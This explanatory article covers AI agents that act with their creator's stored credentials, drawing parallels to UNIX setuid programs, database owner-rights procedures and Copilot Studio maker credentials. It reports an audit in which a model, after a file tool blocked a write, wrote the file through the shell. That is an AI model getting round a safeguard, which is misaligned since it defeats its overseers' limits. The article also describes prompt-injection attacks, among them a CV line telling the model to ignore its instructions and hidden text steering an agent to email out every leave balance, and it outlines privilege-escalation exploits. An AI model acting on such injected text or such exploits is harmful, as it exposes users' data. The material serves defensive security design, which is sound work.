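# AI agents that run with their creator's permissions (setuid-style delegation)

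## What it means for an agent to carry its creator's authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, for example by looking things up, sending messages or changing records. Each step needs somebody's permission. Some agents use the permissions of the person running them. Others use a standing grant from the person or organisation that built them, and anyone who may run the agent can use that grant through it, including people who could not open the same data themselves. The operating system UNIX has long offered something similar for ordinary programs. A marker on the program file, called the setuid bit, makes the program run with its owner's permissions whoever starts it. The term "setuid-style delegation" comes from this marker, but companies that sell agent platforms have their own names for the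 arrangement.

Suppose a company keeps the remaining leave of its 2,000 employees in one table, with a row for each person. Employees are allowed to know their own balances, but ordinary employees can't access the table, so they write to HR and wait. Ruth, who works in HR and can read the whole table, builds an agent to answer them. She writes its instructions and adds a tool, which is conventional software that the model can call with inputs to get a result. This tool looks up data in the leave table. The database requires a sign-in, so Ruth signs in once and lets the platform keep the proof, called a stored credential. She then shares the agent with the whole company. Dana, an engineer, asks it how many days she has left. The model calls the tool, the tool presents Ruth's credential, the database returns a row, and Dana receives the model's answer that she has eleven days.

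Ruth is the agent's creator and Dana is its invoker. The agent definition consists of the instructions, the tool, the database connection and the sharing settings. The database checked Ruth's permissions and never checked Dana's.

The database log will probably show Ruth as well. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, reserves "delegation" for grants that the owner can revoke separately and that leave a record of who used them. Passing on one's own credential meets neither condition, and the report classes it as impersonation. Ruth could get closer to real delegation by connecting the agent through a service account, a non-human account with its own permissions. That would make the log clearer and the grant easier to withdraw, but Dana would still be using the agent to reach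 a table she cannot open herself.

### Whose permissions apply

The options can be written as sets of permissions, where a permission is an operation together with the thing it applies to, such as "read row 417". Let U be the invoker's permissions and C the creator's. Let G be the attached authority, the part of C that stays with the agent definition whoever runs it. Let A be a configured list that sets the upper limit on what the agent may access. A and G can contain the same entries and still have opposite effects, because A only removes permissions from an invoker, while G supplies permissions the invoker may lack.

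| Arrangement | Permissions in force | Rows of the leave table open to the agent when Dana runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Running as the invoker | U | 0 |
| Intersection rule | U ∩ A | 0 |
| Running on attached authority | G | 2,000 |
| Mixed connections | U ∪ G | 2,000, along with whatever Dana can reach in her own connected accounts |

Running as the invoker is the easiest arrangement to reason about. The agent acts under Dana's sign-in and, according to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, cannot do anything for a user that the user isn't permitted to do. But if Dana can read ten years of engineering documents, an agent that needs only one of them can read them all, and so can anyone who gains control of the agent while it is running for her.

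The intersection rule deals with that by letting the agent do only what both the invoker and the agent are permitted to do. The software company Red Hat demonstrated the rule with five documents. Bob belongs to Finance and Admin, so on his own he can open the finance report, the admin policies and a public summary. When he uses a summarising agent limited to Finance and Engineering, the only overlap is Finance, so he can reach only the finance report and the public summary. Another agent's limit covers every department, but it still cannot show Bob the HR guidelines because he has no HR access. When one agent calls another, the policy engine intersects the permissions of the user and every agent in the chain, so each further call can narrow access but never widen it.

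With attached authority, U drops out of the formula. Microsoft calls this "maker-provided credentials" and warns in its documentation that it can lead to oversharing. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* says that sharing a Custom Agent gives a customer's team access to everything the agent can see, including resources the users cannot open themselves. Mixed connections arise when a creator chooses separately for each application. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes the choice as between an "end-user account" and an "agent-owned account". An agent with one connection of each kind draws on both sets, though each connection uses only its own credential.

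From here on, the most important set is G \ U, the permissions in G that are not in U. In the leave example, it covers all 2,000 rows. Ruth built the agent to give Dana access to her own row, which Dana could otherwise get only by writing to HR. But the set also includes the other 1,999 rows, so it creates a risk of exposing her colleagues' balances. Under the intersection rule, the agent has only the permissions in U ∩ A, all of which Dana already has, so she can't see her colleagues' balances or her own through it.

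Defenders of the intersection rule can reasonably argue that the fault lies in U, because the database should grant Dana the one row she is entitled to read. U and the intersection would then both contain "read row 417", and the agent could answer her question without attached authority. This is the better design where the database can express such a rule. But it needs row-level permissions, a database account for each of 2,000 people, and someone with the time and standing to set it up, none of which Ruth needs with attached authority.

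Some agents also run with no invoker. If a timer starts the leave agent every Monday to chase unapproved requests, U is empty, and so is its intersection with any other set. In Red Hat's demonstration, the policy engine refuses any request that has no user behind it, so the agents cannot act on their own. An agent that runs unattended therefore needs authority of some kind attached to it.

### How the tool sets the exposure

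Ruth's credential opens 2,000 rows whatever she does next. How many of them Dana can get at depends on the tool.

If the tool takes no input from the model, the platform passes it Dana's identity from her sign-in, and it fetches only her row. Whatever Dana types, and however badly the model misreads it, the tool can return only Dana's balance. Ruth could save herself some work by installing a general query tool instead, where the model writes a database query and the tool runs it. This is more useful, because Dana can ask how her balance will look after a week off in June and the model can work out which columns it needs. But she can also ask for everybody with fewer than three days left and get a list of names.

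A tool that looks up a balance by employee number returns only one row per call, but if the model fills in the number, Dana can ask for 418, then 419, and have the whole table after 2,000 calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. The number 418 is correctly formatted, so a format check would not reveal that Dana isn't allowed to look up that employee's balance.

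Let T be the set of permissions that the tool's code can exercise for a given invoker. By running the agent, she gains (G ∩ T) \ U. With the own-row tool, she gains one row, the one she is allowed to know. With the query tool or the lookup by number, she gains 2,000. G and C are the same in all three cases, so an administrator who audits only the credential can't distinguish a harmless agent from one that leaks data.

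Ruth might instead leave the query tool in place and instruct the model to disclose only the caller's own balance. The model may well comply nearly every time, but it would then be deciding who sees what. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, advises against this and recommends that systems treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself. The own-row tool meets that standard. However, the rule "one employee, one row" exists only in Ruth's tool, so the next person in HR who connects an agent to the same table will have to write it again.

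### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone not entitled to the result. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story he calls "nearly true", from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX. To make that possible, the company's engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there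 and let it overwrite the billing records.

In the notation above, the billing file was in G \ U and the compiler ran with U ∪ G. Hardy attributes the problem to that union. The compiler got its authority from two sources, the user for the debugging file and the license for the statistics, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given write.

He then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some users had rightful access to SYSX. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to extend the list each time a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to re-examine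 every place where the compiler wrote a file. Ruth is in the same position if she later reconnects her agent through an account that can also read salaries.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his output file. He would have none for the billing file, so he could not direct the compiler to it. Bucci and colleagues attribute this kind of vulnerability to separating the choice of a resource from the permission to use it. Ruth's lookup by employee number has this flaw because the number selects the row, her credential grants access to it, and nothing links the two. In the own-row tool, Dana's sign-in determines both the row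 and the permission to use it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as an agent accessing something that the agent has permission to reach and the authenticated user does not. In the paper's example, a user gets all employee salaries by asking an agent with access to the HR database, which is plainly a breach. But Dana's request for her own balance also meets this definition, because the balance is in G \ U. The definition assumes the intersection rule, under which an agent should act with the user's permissions. For agents like Ruth's, whose creator meant to lend out part of her access, it counts too much as an attack, and one must also ask whether the invoker was entitled to the result. That can't be determined from the database's permission table, because Dana's entitlement was never recorded there.

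### Prompt injection, and two attackers

Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time it was given the same file name, but a language model works from text, some of which comes from people with no authority to instruct it. Prompt injection is text that a model is given as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so.

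The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels. A language model has only one channel, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C argues that there may never be a complete fix. Filters for known phrases do not help much, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly (Hardy's list of forbidden file names had a similar problem). David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the agent's tools directly.

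Not every instruction in outside text is an attack. Siu and colleagues point out that a recipe telling an agent to bake at 350°F is also an instruction from a stranger. They call an instruction indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the related point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a document can inform an agent's decisions without gaining any authority over what the agent may do.

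Two different people can exploit attached authority, and the controls work differently against each. One is the invoker. Dana has signed in, is allowed to use the agent, and asks for a colleague's balance. If the agent has a free-form query tool, she may need no trick. If Ruth's instructions forbid the request, Dana can try to get the model to ignore them, which Siu and colleagues call direct prompt injection. She need not be malicious; Surapani and colleagues list careless users as well as hostile ones. She can gain only the part of G \ U that the tool can reach, and under the intersection rule she gains nothing.

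The other attacker cannot run the agent. Suppose Ruth extends it to read the medical certificates that employees forward, and lets it send email. Somebody outside the company adds a line of white text to a certificate, telling the agent to look up every balance and email the list to an outside address. Dana forwards the certificate in good faith. This attacker starts with no permissions, so he can gain every permission the agent has during that run, whether it comes from Dana or Ruth. Mixed connections help him because he can have the agent read the balances with Ruth's credential and send them from Dana's mailbox.

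The intersection rule only partly protects against him. When Dana runs the agent, U ∩ A contains no rows, so he gets none. When Ruth runs it, U contains the whole table, and if A does too, he gets 2,000 rows. The own-row tool limits him to the balance of whichever employee forwarded the certificate. David C describes a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. This means intersecting the permissions in force with those of whoever wrote the text, which leaves nothing if the writer is a stranger. An agent that has just read a stranger's certificate could then no longer look up Dana's leave, so Ruth would have to split the reading and the looking up between separate agents or separate runs.

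Her sharing settings do not help with this second attacker. They decide who may run the agent, and he never has to run it.

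## UNIX programs and database procedures that run as their owner

Users on a shared UNIX machine need to change their own passwords, but all the passwords are in one file. Anyone who could write to that file could lock out a colleague or take over the administrator's account. Ruth has the same problem with the leave table. Since the early 1970s, UNIX has dealt with this problem by letting users run a program with the permissions of the program's owner.

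### One password change, step by step

Suppose Dana has an account on a Linux machine, with user ID 1001. The file of scrambled passwords, `/etc/shadow`, belongs to root, the administrator account, whose user ID is 0. Dana cannot read or write to it. Root also owns the program `/usr/bin/passwd`, and a directory listing shows its mode as `-rwsr-xr-x`. The last `x` lets every user run the program. The `s`, where the owner's `x` would normally be, is the setuid bit.

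When Dana types `passwd`, her shell starts a new process, which uses the exec system call to load the program's code. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks that she may execute the file, finds the setuid bit set, and changes the process's user IDs. Every process has three. The real user ID records who started it, the effective user ID determines what it may access, and the saved user ID holds an ID the process may switch back to.

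| Moment | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's shell | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |
| `passwd`, just after exec | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| A setuid program that has dropped root temporarily | 1001 | 1001 | 0 |
| A setuid program that has dropped root for good | 1001 | 1001 | 1001 |

The program then gets its real user ID, 1001, from the kernel and compares it with the ID of the account to be changed. If Dana had typed `passwd bob`, the two numbers would differ and the program would stop. It also prompts for her current password, in case someone else is using her terminal. Then it locks the file, writes her new entry and exits. Root's authority ends when the process exits, and her shell has been running as 1001 throughout. The last two rows of the table matter for programs that keep running after they no longer need their owner's authority.

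In the notation used for the leave agent, G is everything root may do, and T is roughly "rewrite the entry of the user who ran the program". This lets Dana change one line of one file. But the kernel enforces only G. Only the code of `passwd` limits her to her own line, so a mistake there could expose the whole machine.

Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of UNIX, invented the setuid bit, which was in the system's first version. His employer, Bell Telephone Laboratories, filed for a patent on 9 July 1973, under the title *Protection of Data File Contents*, and received it in January 1979. Ritchie (1979) explains in the patent's abstract that existing systems had separate bits for whether the owner and everyone else could read, write and execute a file. He added the setuid bit to each executable file. The file's owner need not be root. For example, a student who writes a game can set the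 bit on it without an administrator's help, so that anybody who plays can add to a score file that only the student could otherwise change.

Dana's request for her own leave balance fits a formal definition of a confused deputy, and so does a successful password change. The password change fits the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) because `passwd` uses a privilege that Dana lacks. Unlike Hardy's compiler, `passwd` compares two numbers before it writes.

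### The failures behind the safeguards

The kernel runs Dana's process with root's authority, but the process still inherits much from Dana, including its open files, working directory and environment variables (named settings). Many early attacks used these.

One such variable, PATH, lists the directories in which to look for a program. Suppose a setuid program owned by root sends a message by running `mail` without saying which directory `mail` is in. An attacker can write her own program called `mail`, put its directory first in PATH, and have the setuid program run it as root. Other variables control where the system looks for the shared libraries that a program loads. Careful setuid programs therefore discard the inherited environment and build a new one, and the loader ignores the dangerous library variables when it starts a setuid program. The code that removes unsafe settings can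 also have bugs. In 2023 the security company Qualys found an overflow in the GNU C library code that read a variable called GLIBC_TUNABLES and stripped unsafe settings from it before a setuid program ran. A local user could exploit the overflow to become root.

Setuid scripts had a different problem. The kernel reads a script's first line to find out which interpreter should run it, then starts that interpreter, which opens the script again by name. An attacker could run a setuid script through a link and, between the two openings, point the link at her own file, which the interpreter would then run with the script owner's authority. By 1988 the Berkeley version of UNIX no longer allowed setuid scripts, and Linux ignores the setuid bit on them.

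The bit is also only as safe as the file's contents. In early UNIX it survived a write, so if root carelessly left a setuid program writable by others, anybody could replace its code with a shell and keep root's authority. Linux now clears the bit when an unprivileged process writes to the file. It clears it on a change of owner too, because some systems let users give their files away. There, a user could copy a shell, set the bit on her copy, and make root the owner. (Agent platforms have to decide something similar when somebody edits an agent that has authority attached.)

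Dropping privilege was confusing enough that Chen, Wagner and Dean wrote a paper about it, *Setuid Demystified* (2002). A mail server, for example, may need root to open its network port and should then give root up before it handles strangers' messages. The traditional system call for this, also named `setuid`, changes all three IDs if the process has root's privileges. Otherwise it may change only the effective ID and leave the saved one as it was, so an attacker who takes over the process can switch back. Chen, Wagner and Dean built formal models of the ID-changing calls in Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD, and found that calls with the same name behaved differently across systems and that some of the manuals were wrong. They recommended using a call that sets each of the three IDs explicitly, and then checking that it worked.

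In 2000, a flaw in Linux let a local user start the mail server sendmail without the privilege that allows a process to change its IDs freely. Sendmail's instruction to drop root was reasonable, but the call reported success while leaving the saved ID at 0, so the process could become root again.

### Attempts to need the bit less

The program `sudo` lets an administrator write rules about who may run which command, as which user and with which arguments. These rules can limit who uses root's authority and for what, and `sudo` logs the name of the person who made the request. But a rule restricts little if the command it allows can run other commands. Many text editors can open a shell, so if Dana may run one of them as root, she can run any command as root. `sudo` is also a setuid program, and a much more complicated one than `passwd`.

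Linux capabilities, which have little to do with the capabilities that Hardy preferred, shrink G instead by splitting root's authority into about forty parts. `ping` can then have permission to send the special kind of network packet it needs without the rest of root's authority. This works well for `ping` but would help `passwd` very little, because the part that overrides file permissions is enough to rewrite the password file, and anyone who can do that can become root.

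Privilege separation splits a program into a small process that keeps root and a larger one without privileges. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described it in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) for OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote machines. The larger process handles network traffic and can request only a fixed set of operations from the small one. An attacker who takes over the larger process can do little beyond sending those requests. G can therefore stay as large as it was, but the code exposed to strangers no longer has direct access to it.

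Since 2012, Linux has had a flag named no_new_privs that lets the invoker block setuid delegation. Once a process sets it, the kernel ignores setuid bits and file capabilities for that process and everything it starts, and none of them can remove the flag. `passwd` and `sudo` therefore stop working. A user can set the flag to keep an untrusted program from gaining root's authority by starting a setuid program, although the untrusted program may still be able to send a request to a service that already has that authority.

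Such services are the most thorough replacement. The system starts the service in a clean environment, the user's program sends it a message, and the kernel tells the service which user sent it. `run0`, a `sudo` alternative released in 2024 as part of the Linux service manager systemd, works this way. The privileged process no longer inherits open files or environment variables from the caller, so the main remaining risk is the message itself.

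Two flaws that researchers disclosed in June 2025 show weaknesses that remain in these designs. Rich Mirch of the security company Stratascale found the first in `sudo`. Its `--chroot` option let a user choose a directory for `sudo` to treat as the top of the file system. Recent versions switched to that directory while still checking whether the rules allowed the command. During that check, `sudo` read a configuration file from the directory and loaded the library that the file named, with root's authority. An attacker could supply both files and didn't need to appear in any of the administrator's rules, because any user can start `sudo` and it loaded the library before deciding whether to allow the command.

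The second, which Qualys found, was in a library used by udisks, a service that manages disks. A user logged in at the machine could give the service a disk image and ask it to resize the file system inside. To resize it, the library mounted the image without the option that tells the kernel to ignore setuid bits. If the image contained a setuid shell owned by root, the user could run it and become root. The service had correctly identified the user, and she was allowed to request the resize.

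### Database procedures

Databases have a closer equivalent to Ruth's agent, because they can lend out access to particular rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a function normally runs with its caller's permissions. If its creator marks it `SECURITY DEFINER`, it runs with its owner's. Ruth could write one for the leave table:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION my_leave() RETURNS integer
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
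SET search_path = hr, pg_temp
AS $$ SELECT days_left FROM leave WHERE login = session_user $$;
```

Inside this function, `current_user` is Ruth and `session_user` is whoever signed in to the database, like the effective and real user IDs in UNIX. Dana can call the function to get her own balance, but she still can't open the table. By default, PostgreSQL lets every user run a new function, so for anything more sensitive Ruth would first have to withdraw that permission and grant it to the right people.

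The third line prevents a version of the PATH attack. When a function refers to a table without naming its schema (a named group of tables), PostgreSQL searches a list of schemas for it. Unless the function sets that list, PostgreSQL uses the caller's. Suppose another of Ruth's functions approves a leave request after checking that the caller is in the table `managers`. Dana creates a temporary table, also called `managers`, with her own name in it. PostgreSQL searches temporary tables first by default, so the function finds hers and approves the request. The PostgreSQL manual recommends setting the list inside the function, with only trusted schemas in it and `pg_temp`, the schema for temporary tables, at the end.

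If Ruth gives `my_leave` to her agent, the agent signs in to the database with Ruth's stored credential. `session_user` is then Ruth in every conversation, so Dana would learn how many days Ruth has left. The function is correct, but it relies on `session_user` being the person who is asking. The agent platform must either sign in as Dana or pass her identity to the function in a way that neither she nor the model can alter.

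Snowflake, a cloud database, has the opposite default. Its stored procedures run with owner's rights unless their creator chooses caller's rights. A procedure with owner's rights can, for example, delete old records for somebody who has no general permission to delete from the table. It can't read the caller's session variables, and it looks up table names given without a schema in its own schema, so much of the environment cleaning happens automatically. Snowflake also offers restricted caller's rights, which follow the intersection rule by letting a procedure use only those of the caller's permissions that an administrator has approved for such use.

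The same choice applies to agents, because the creator of an agent in Snowflake's Cortex Agents can add a stored procedure as a tool. A procedure with caller's rights can do only what the invoker could do herself, while one with owner's rights runs with its owner's permissions, even if every other tool in the agent runs as the invoker. An administrator who wants to know what the agent can access therefore has to check the setting on each procedure, as well as who may use the agent. The procedure's owner may also be someone other than the agent's creator, and may have written it years earlier for a few careful colleagues.

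### Where the comparison with agents holds, and where it breaks

The comparison holds quite well for how authority is granted. Permission to execute the file corresponds to the agent's sharing settings, and the file's owner corresponds to the creator whose credential the agent uses. The real user ID corresponds to the invoker's sign-in, if the platform passes that on to the tools. The old advice also applies to agents, which should have less authority, identify the caller, and not let the caller choose where they look things up.

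The comparison with setuid programs fails because an agent reads text to decide what to do. `passwd` scrambles and stores whatever Dana types as her new password, and no password can make it edit Bob's entry instead. Setuid programs have had plenty of bugs, but programmers can find a bug, fix it, and expect the fix to hold. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that operating-system permissions assume stable intentions and programs that request each operation explicitly, whereas agents choose their tools as they go. Like Surapani and colleagues, they would have ordinary code decide what an agent may do. Their position paper reports no experiments, but privilege separation in OpenSSH is a working precedent. The part with authority accepts only a few kinds of request, whatever the exposed part asks for.

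Setuid scripts are probably a better comparison than `passwd`. Like a script, an agent definition is largely text that a general-purpose interpreter reads at run time. UNIX systems stopped honouring the setuid bit on scripts because the file was opened twice, and an attacker could swap it between the two openings. Some systems fixed this race. A language model poses a more basic problem because, as the interpreter, it may take new instructions from any document it reads while running.

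Surapani and colleagues add that the chain of authority is spread over many systems. In their example, a user authorises one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. On a single UNIX machine, one kernel keeps track of the real user ID as one program starts another. The payment service has no such record, so it can check who is calling but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

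The most systematic comparison so far is *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), named after a processor's most privileged mode. The researchers looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in coding agents, which read files and run commands on a developer's machine. They judged that 11 were present with essentially the same meaning and 65 were missing. Another 26 have a working equivalent, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that the agent can bypass. The remaining 14, which they call "mutated", are present but behave differently.

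The audit classifies setuid as mutated. Its row for setuid lists no agent counterpart, with a note that escalation happens through model input rather than a mechanism. It cites Chen, Wagner and Dean for the UNIX side, but none of the audit's thirteen experiments tested setuid, so the verdict rests on analysis. The row also concerns coding agents, which differ from Ruth's agent because they normally run as the developer who started them and have no second person's authority to gain. Ruth's agent does have a mechanism, the stored credential, which gives it her authority before anyone types anything. Model input then affects how the agent uses that authority. The row therefore describes half of the problem with attached authority, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that agents have nothing like the setuid bit.

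The audit's experiments tested some of the protections that setuid programs depend on. Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in containers, with no one present to approve actions, and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs they replaced the model with a script to find out what the surrounding software would block regardless of the model's behavior.

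One of those protections stops Dana from inspecting the memory or environment of a process running as root. In the audit, the agent's tools ran as the same user as everything else, and a process could read another's environment variables, including secret keys. When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it printed it in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the secret every time. The researchers attribute this to the model's behaviour, since the software would have allowed it to print the secret. A hosted platform that keeps credentials on its own servers may well protect them better, but the audit didn't cover any.

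Saved sessions raise the same issue as the inherited environment. All three tools can resume an earlier conversation from a file, and in eight of eight runs each, they loaded a forged entry as though the user had written it. The attacker would need write access to the file, so the attack isn't easy, but none of the tools checked where the entry came from.

Li and colleagues judge defences by the criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be simple enough to verify. They argue that a rule in an agent's instructions fails all three criteria because it reaches the model alongside the text it is supposed to control. Putting the rule in code is necessary but may not be enough. For example, code in Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project's directory.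 The researchers turned off approval prompts and gave the model a task that required such a write. In all five runs, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Five runs on one version of one product can't establish how often this happens, and the researchers don't claim a rate. But even one such run shows a creator that limiting one tool doesn't limit an agent that also has a general tool like the shell.

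## Microsoft Copilot Studio and maker-provided credentials

Microsoft designed Copilot Studio so that office workers could build agents with little or no code. It calls the person who builds an agent the maker. For each tool, the maker chooses whose credentials the agent will use. With end-user credentials, invokers sign in to the outside service themselves. With maker-provided credentials, the agent uses the maker's sign-in for everybody, as Ruth's leave agent does.

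In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to set up this kind of agent. He had read-only access to ServiceNow, where companies keep IT support tickets and other internal requests, and he wanted an agent that could look things up there for teammates who had no connection to it. A few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned him that publishing the agent would use his credentials, and he had agreed. Now the warning no longer appeared, and the agent prompted each teammate for a ServiceNow connection. Someone answering for Microsoft gave him advice that he later called wrong. A coworker then told him about the "credentials to use" field in the tool's additional details. He changed it to "maker-provided credentials", and the agent worked.

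It is reasonable to want this, since Duffy could have looked up the answers and passed them on himself, and the agent saves him the trouble. But if he did it by hand, he would see each question and could refuse to share, say, a ticket about a colleague's disciplinary case. With the agent, nobody makes that check unless he builds it in.

### From the maker's sign-in to a colleague's answer

Duffy's tool is a connector, ready-made software that passes requests to another company's service. When he adds it, he signs in to ServiceNow through OAuth, a standard in which a service gives software a token to use instead of a password. The platform saves this sign-in as a connection. According to Microsoft's *Configure and manage connections*, the agent's settings list every connection with its status and the tools that use it. If a connection's credentials are no longer valid, it appears as "expired",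 and someone has to sign in again before the agent can use it.

Microsoft states that Copilot Studio stores no credentials, but its page on the administrator's control mentions "stored maker credentials". The two statements probably differ because the connection belongs to the Power Platform, the family of business tools on which Microsoft built Copilot Studio. Either way, Duffy's sign-in stays usable after he closes his browser.

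He then publishes the agent to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and shares it with his team. Suppose a colleague, Priya, asks whether IT has approved her new laptop. As in Ruth's agent, the model calls the tool. The connector sends the request with Duffy's token, so ServiceNow checks what Duffy may read, and Priya gets her answer. With end-user credentials, the agent would have asked Priya to sign in to ServiceNow, and she could not have continued without an account there.

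Microsoft has a separate setting for who may talk to an agent. An administrator can require every user to sign in with a Microsoft account, but that doesn't change the credentials that the ServiceNow tool uses, so Priya can still read tickets as Duffy after she signs in with her own account.

ServiceNow's log will normally show Duffy's name, just as the leave database's log would show Ruth's. If Priya's team makes four hundred lookups in a night, a ServiceNow administrator who notices them will ask Duffy about it. To find Priya, an investigator needs Microsoft's records. According to ITWeb's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?*, an October 2026 article promoting a consultancy's services, Copilot Studio logs user interactions in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, as events with a reference to the conversation. Retrieving the text of the conversation requires a separate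 tool, some channels produce no log, and each organisation chooses how long to keep the records. The investigator would probably have to match timestamps in the two systems, which gets difficult if several people used the agent in the same minute.

### The risks Microsoft describes

Microsoft advises makers to use their own credentials only when the risk is low or when access to the service is "implicit", meaning roughly that anyone using the agent may have the information. Its examples are a weather forecast and the phone number of the support team for a given postal code. For data that only certain people may see, it recommends user authentication. Duffy's tickets fall between these cases, because he thought it was fine for his team to see them but ServiceNow had no record of that decision.

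In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a list of ten mistakes they had seen organisations make with Copilot Studio agents. One is "author authentication", an older name for maker-provided credentials. The researchers think makers often leave it on by accident. A maker uses her own sign-in for convenience while testing, then publishes the agent without changing the setting.

They also warn that author authentication weakens separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, a company may require a manager to approve every buyer's purchase request. If the manager builds an agent that can approve purchases with her credentials and shares it with the buyers, a buyer can use it to approve his own request. The purchasing system will record the manager as the approver, so the purchase will appear to comply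 with the rule.

The researchers consider some cases with MCP tools more severe. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and a single MCP server can offer many operations. If the tool runs on maker credentials, an attacker who can influence the agent can trigger those operations in the maker's name. Makers also copy MCP tools from one agent to another, or leave them active after the project has ended. Ruth knew what her own-row tool could do because she wrote it, but a maker who connects an MCP server may never have read the full list of its operations.

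The list also includes agents that people have stopped using. An agent that nobody has opened for months is still available to everyone the maker shared it with, and any tool that uses the maker's credentials may still run. Microsoft provides searches for its security product, Defender, that find published agents unused for 30 days and dormant connections that use author authentication.

Some agents have no owner because the maker has left or the company has disabled her account. ITWeb's article says that when the company deletes the account, a shared agent has no owner until an administrator assigns one. The agent may keep running in the meantime. A connection that depends on the maker's sign-in will probably fail eventually, but one that uses an API key (a fixed secret that a service accepts from any software presenting it) may keep working indefinitely, with nobody left who knows what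 it can access.

The researchers illustrate the list with a help desk agent. A support team member connects the agent to a company database through an MCP tool, then turns off the sign-in requirement because only employees are supposed to use it. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten problems in this agent. Anyone with the link can use it without signing in, so the platform can't identify them or apply their permissions.

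### Which credentials are the default

Microsoft's statements about defaults seem to contradict each other, partly because they refer to different settings. Microsoft writes on its page about the administrator's control that both end-user and maker-provided credentials are enabled by default. This means that makers in an environment (a container with its own agents, data and policies) can choose either type until an administrator removes one. This default does not determine which type a new tool starts with.

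Microsoft lists user authentication as the default for connectors and for flows (automated sequences of steps that an agent can run as a tool). If a maker changes it to author authentication, an automatic security scan warns her before she publishes, but she can publish anyway. Duffy's case is consistent with this default, since the agent asked his teammates for their own connections until he changed the setting.

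In the February post, Microsoft's researchers write that makers may allow author authentication "because it is the default setting of certain tools". A later version of the post keeps that explanation and adds that Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default. Both statements can be true if some tools are exceptions to the general default, but Microsoft doesn't name the exceptions.

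*Inside Copilot Studio*, by BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity and access products, says Copilot Studio "often" preselects the maker's credentials when a maker sets up a tool. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart described them as the default, without that qualification. Given Microsoft's documentation and Duffy's experience, his description is too broad for connectors and flows, though it may be right for other tools. The default may also have changed over time, since Duffy saw the product behave differently within a few weeks. An administrator has to check each tool to know its default.

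### The administrator's control and its cost

Administrators can block maker-provided credentials instead of leaving the choice to makers. The "Control maker credential options" setting in the Power Platform admin center lets them allow end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials or both. They can apply it to one environment or to a group of environments, and an environment in a group can't opt out.

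If she removes maker-provided credentials, the change applies to existing and new agents within about a minute. Every tool in every agent in the environment then needs the invoker's credentials. Microsoft says this includes any flows inside the agent, and that the control also blocks the use of stored API keys. People who used an agent without signing in to the outside service will now get a sign-in request. Those with an account there can keep using the agent's tools for that service, but Duffy's teammates, who don't have one, would lose access again.

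In the notation used earlier, the control replaces G with U, so a curious colleague can no longer use an agent to read what only its maker may read. It also prevents harm from a maker's careless choice during testing. An attacker can still use prompt injection to misuse the invoker's own permissions.

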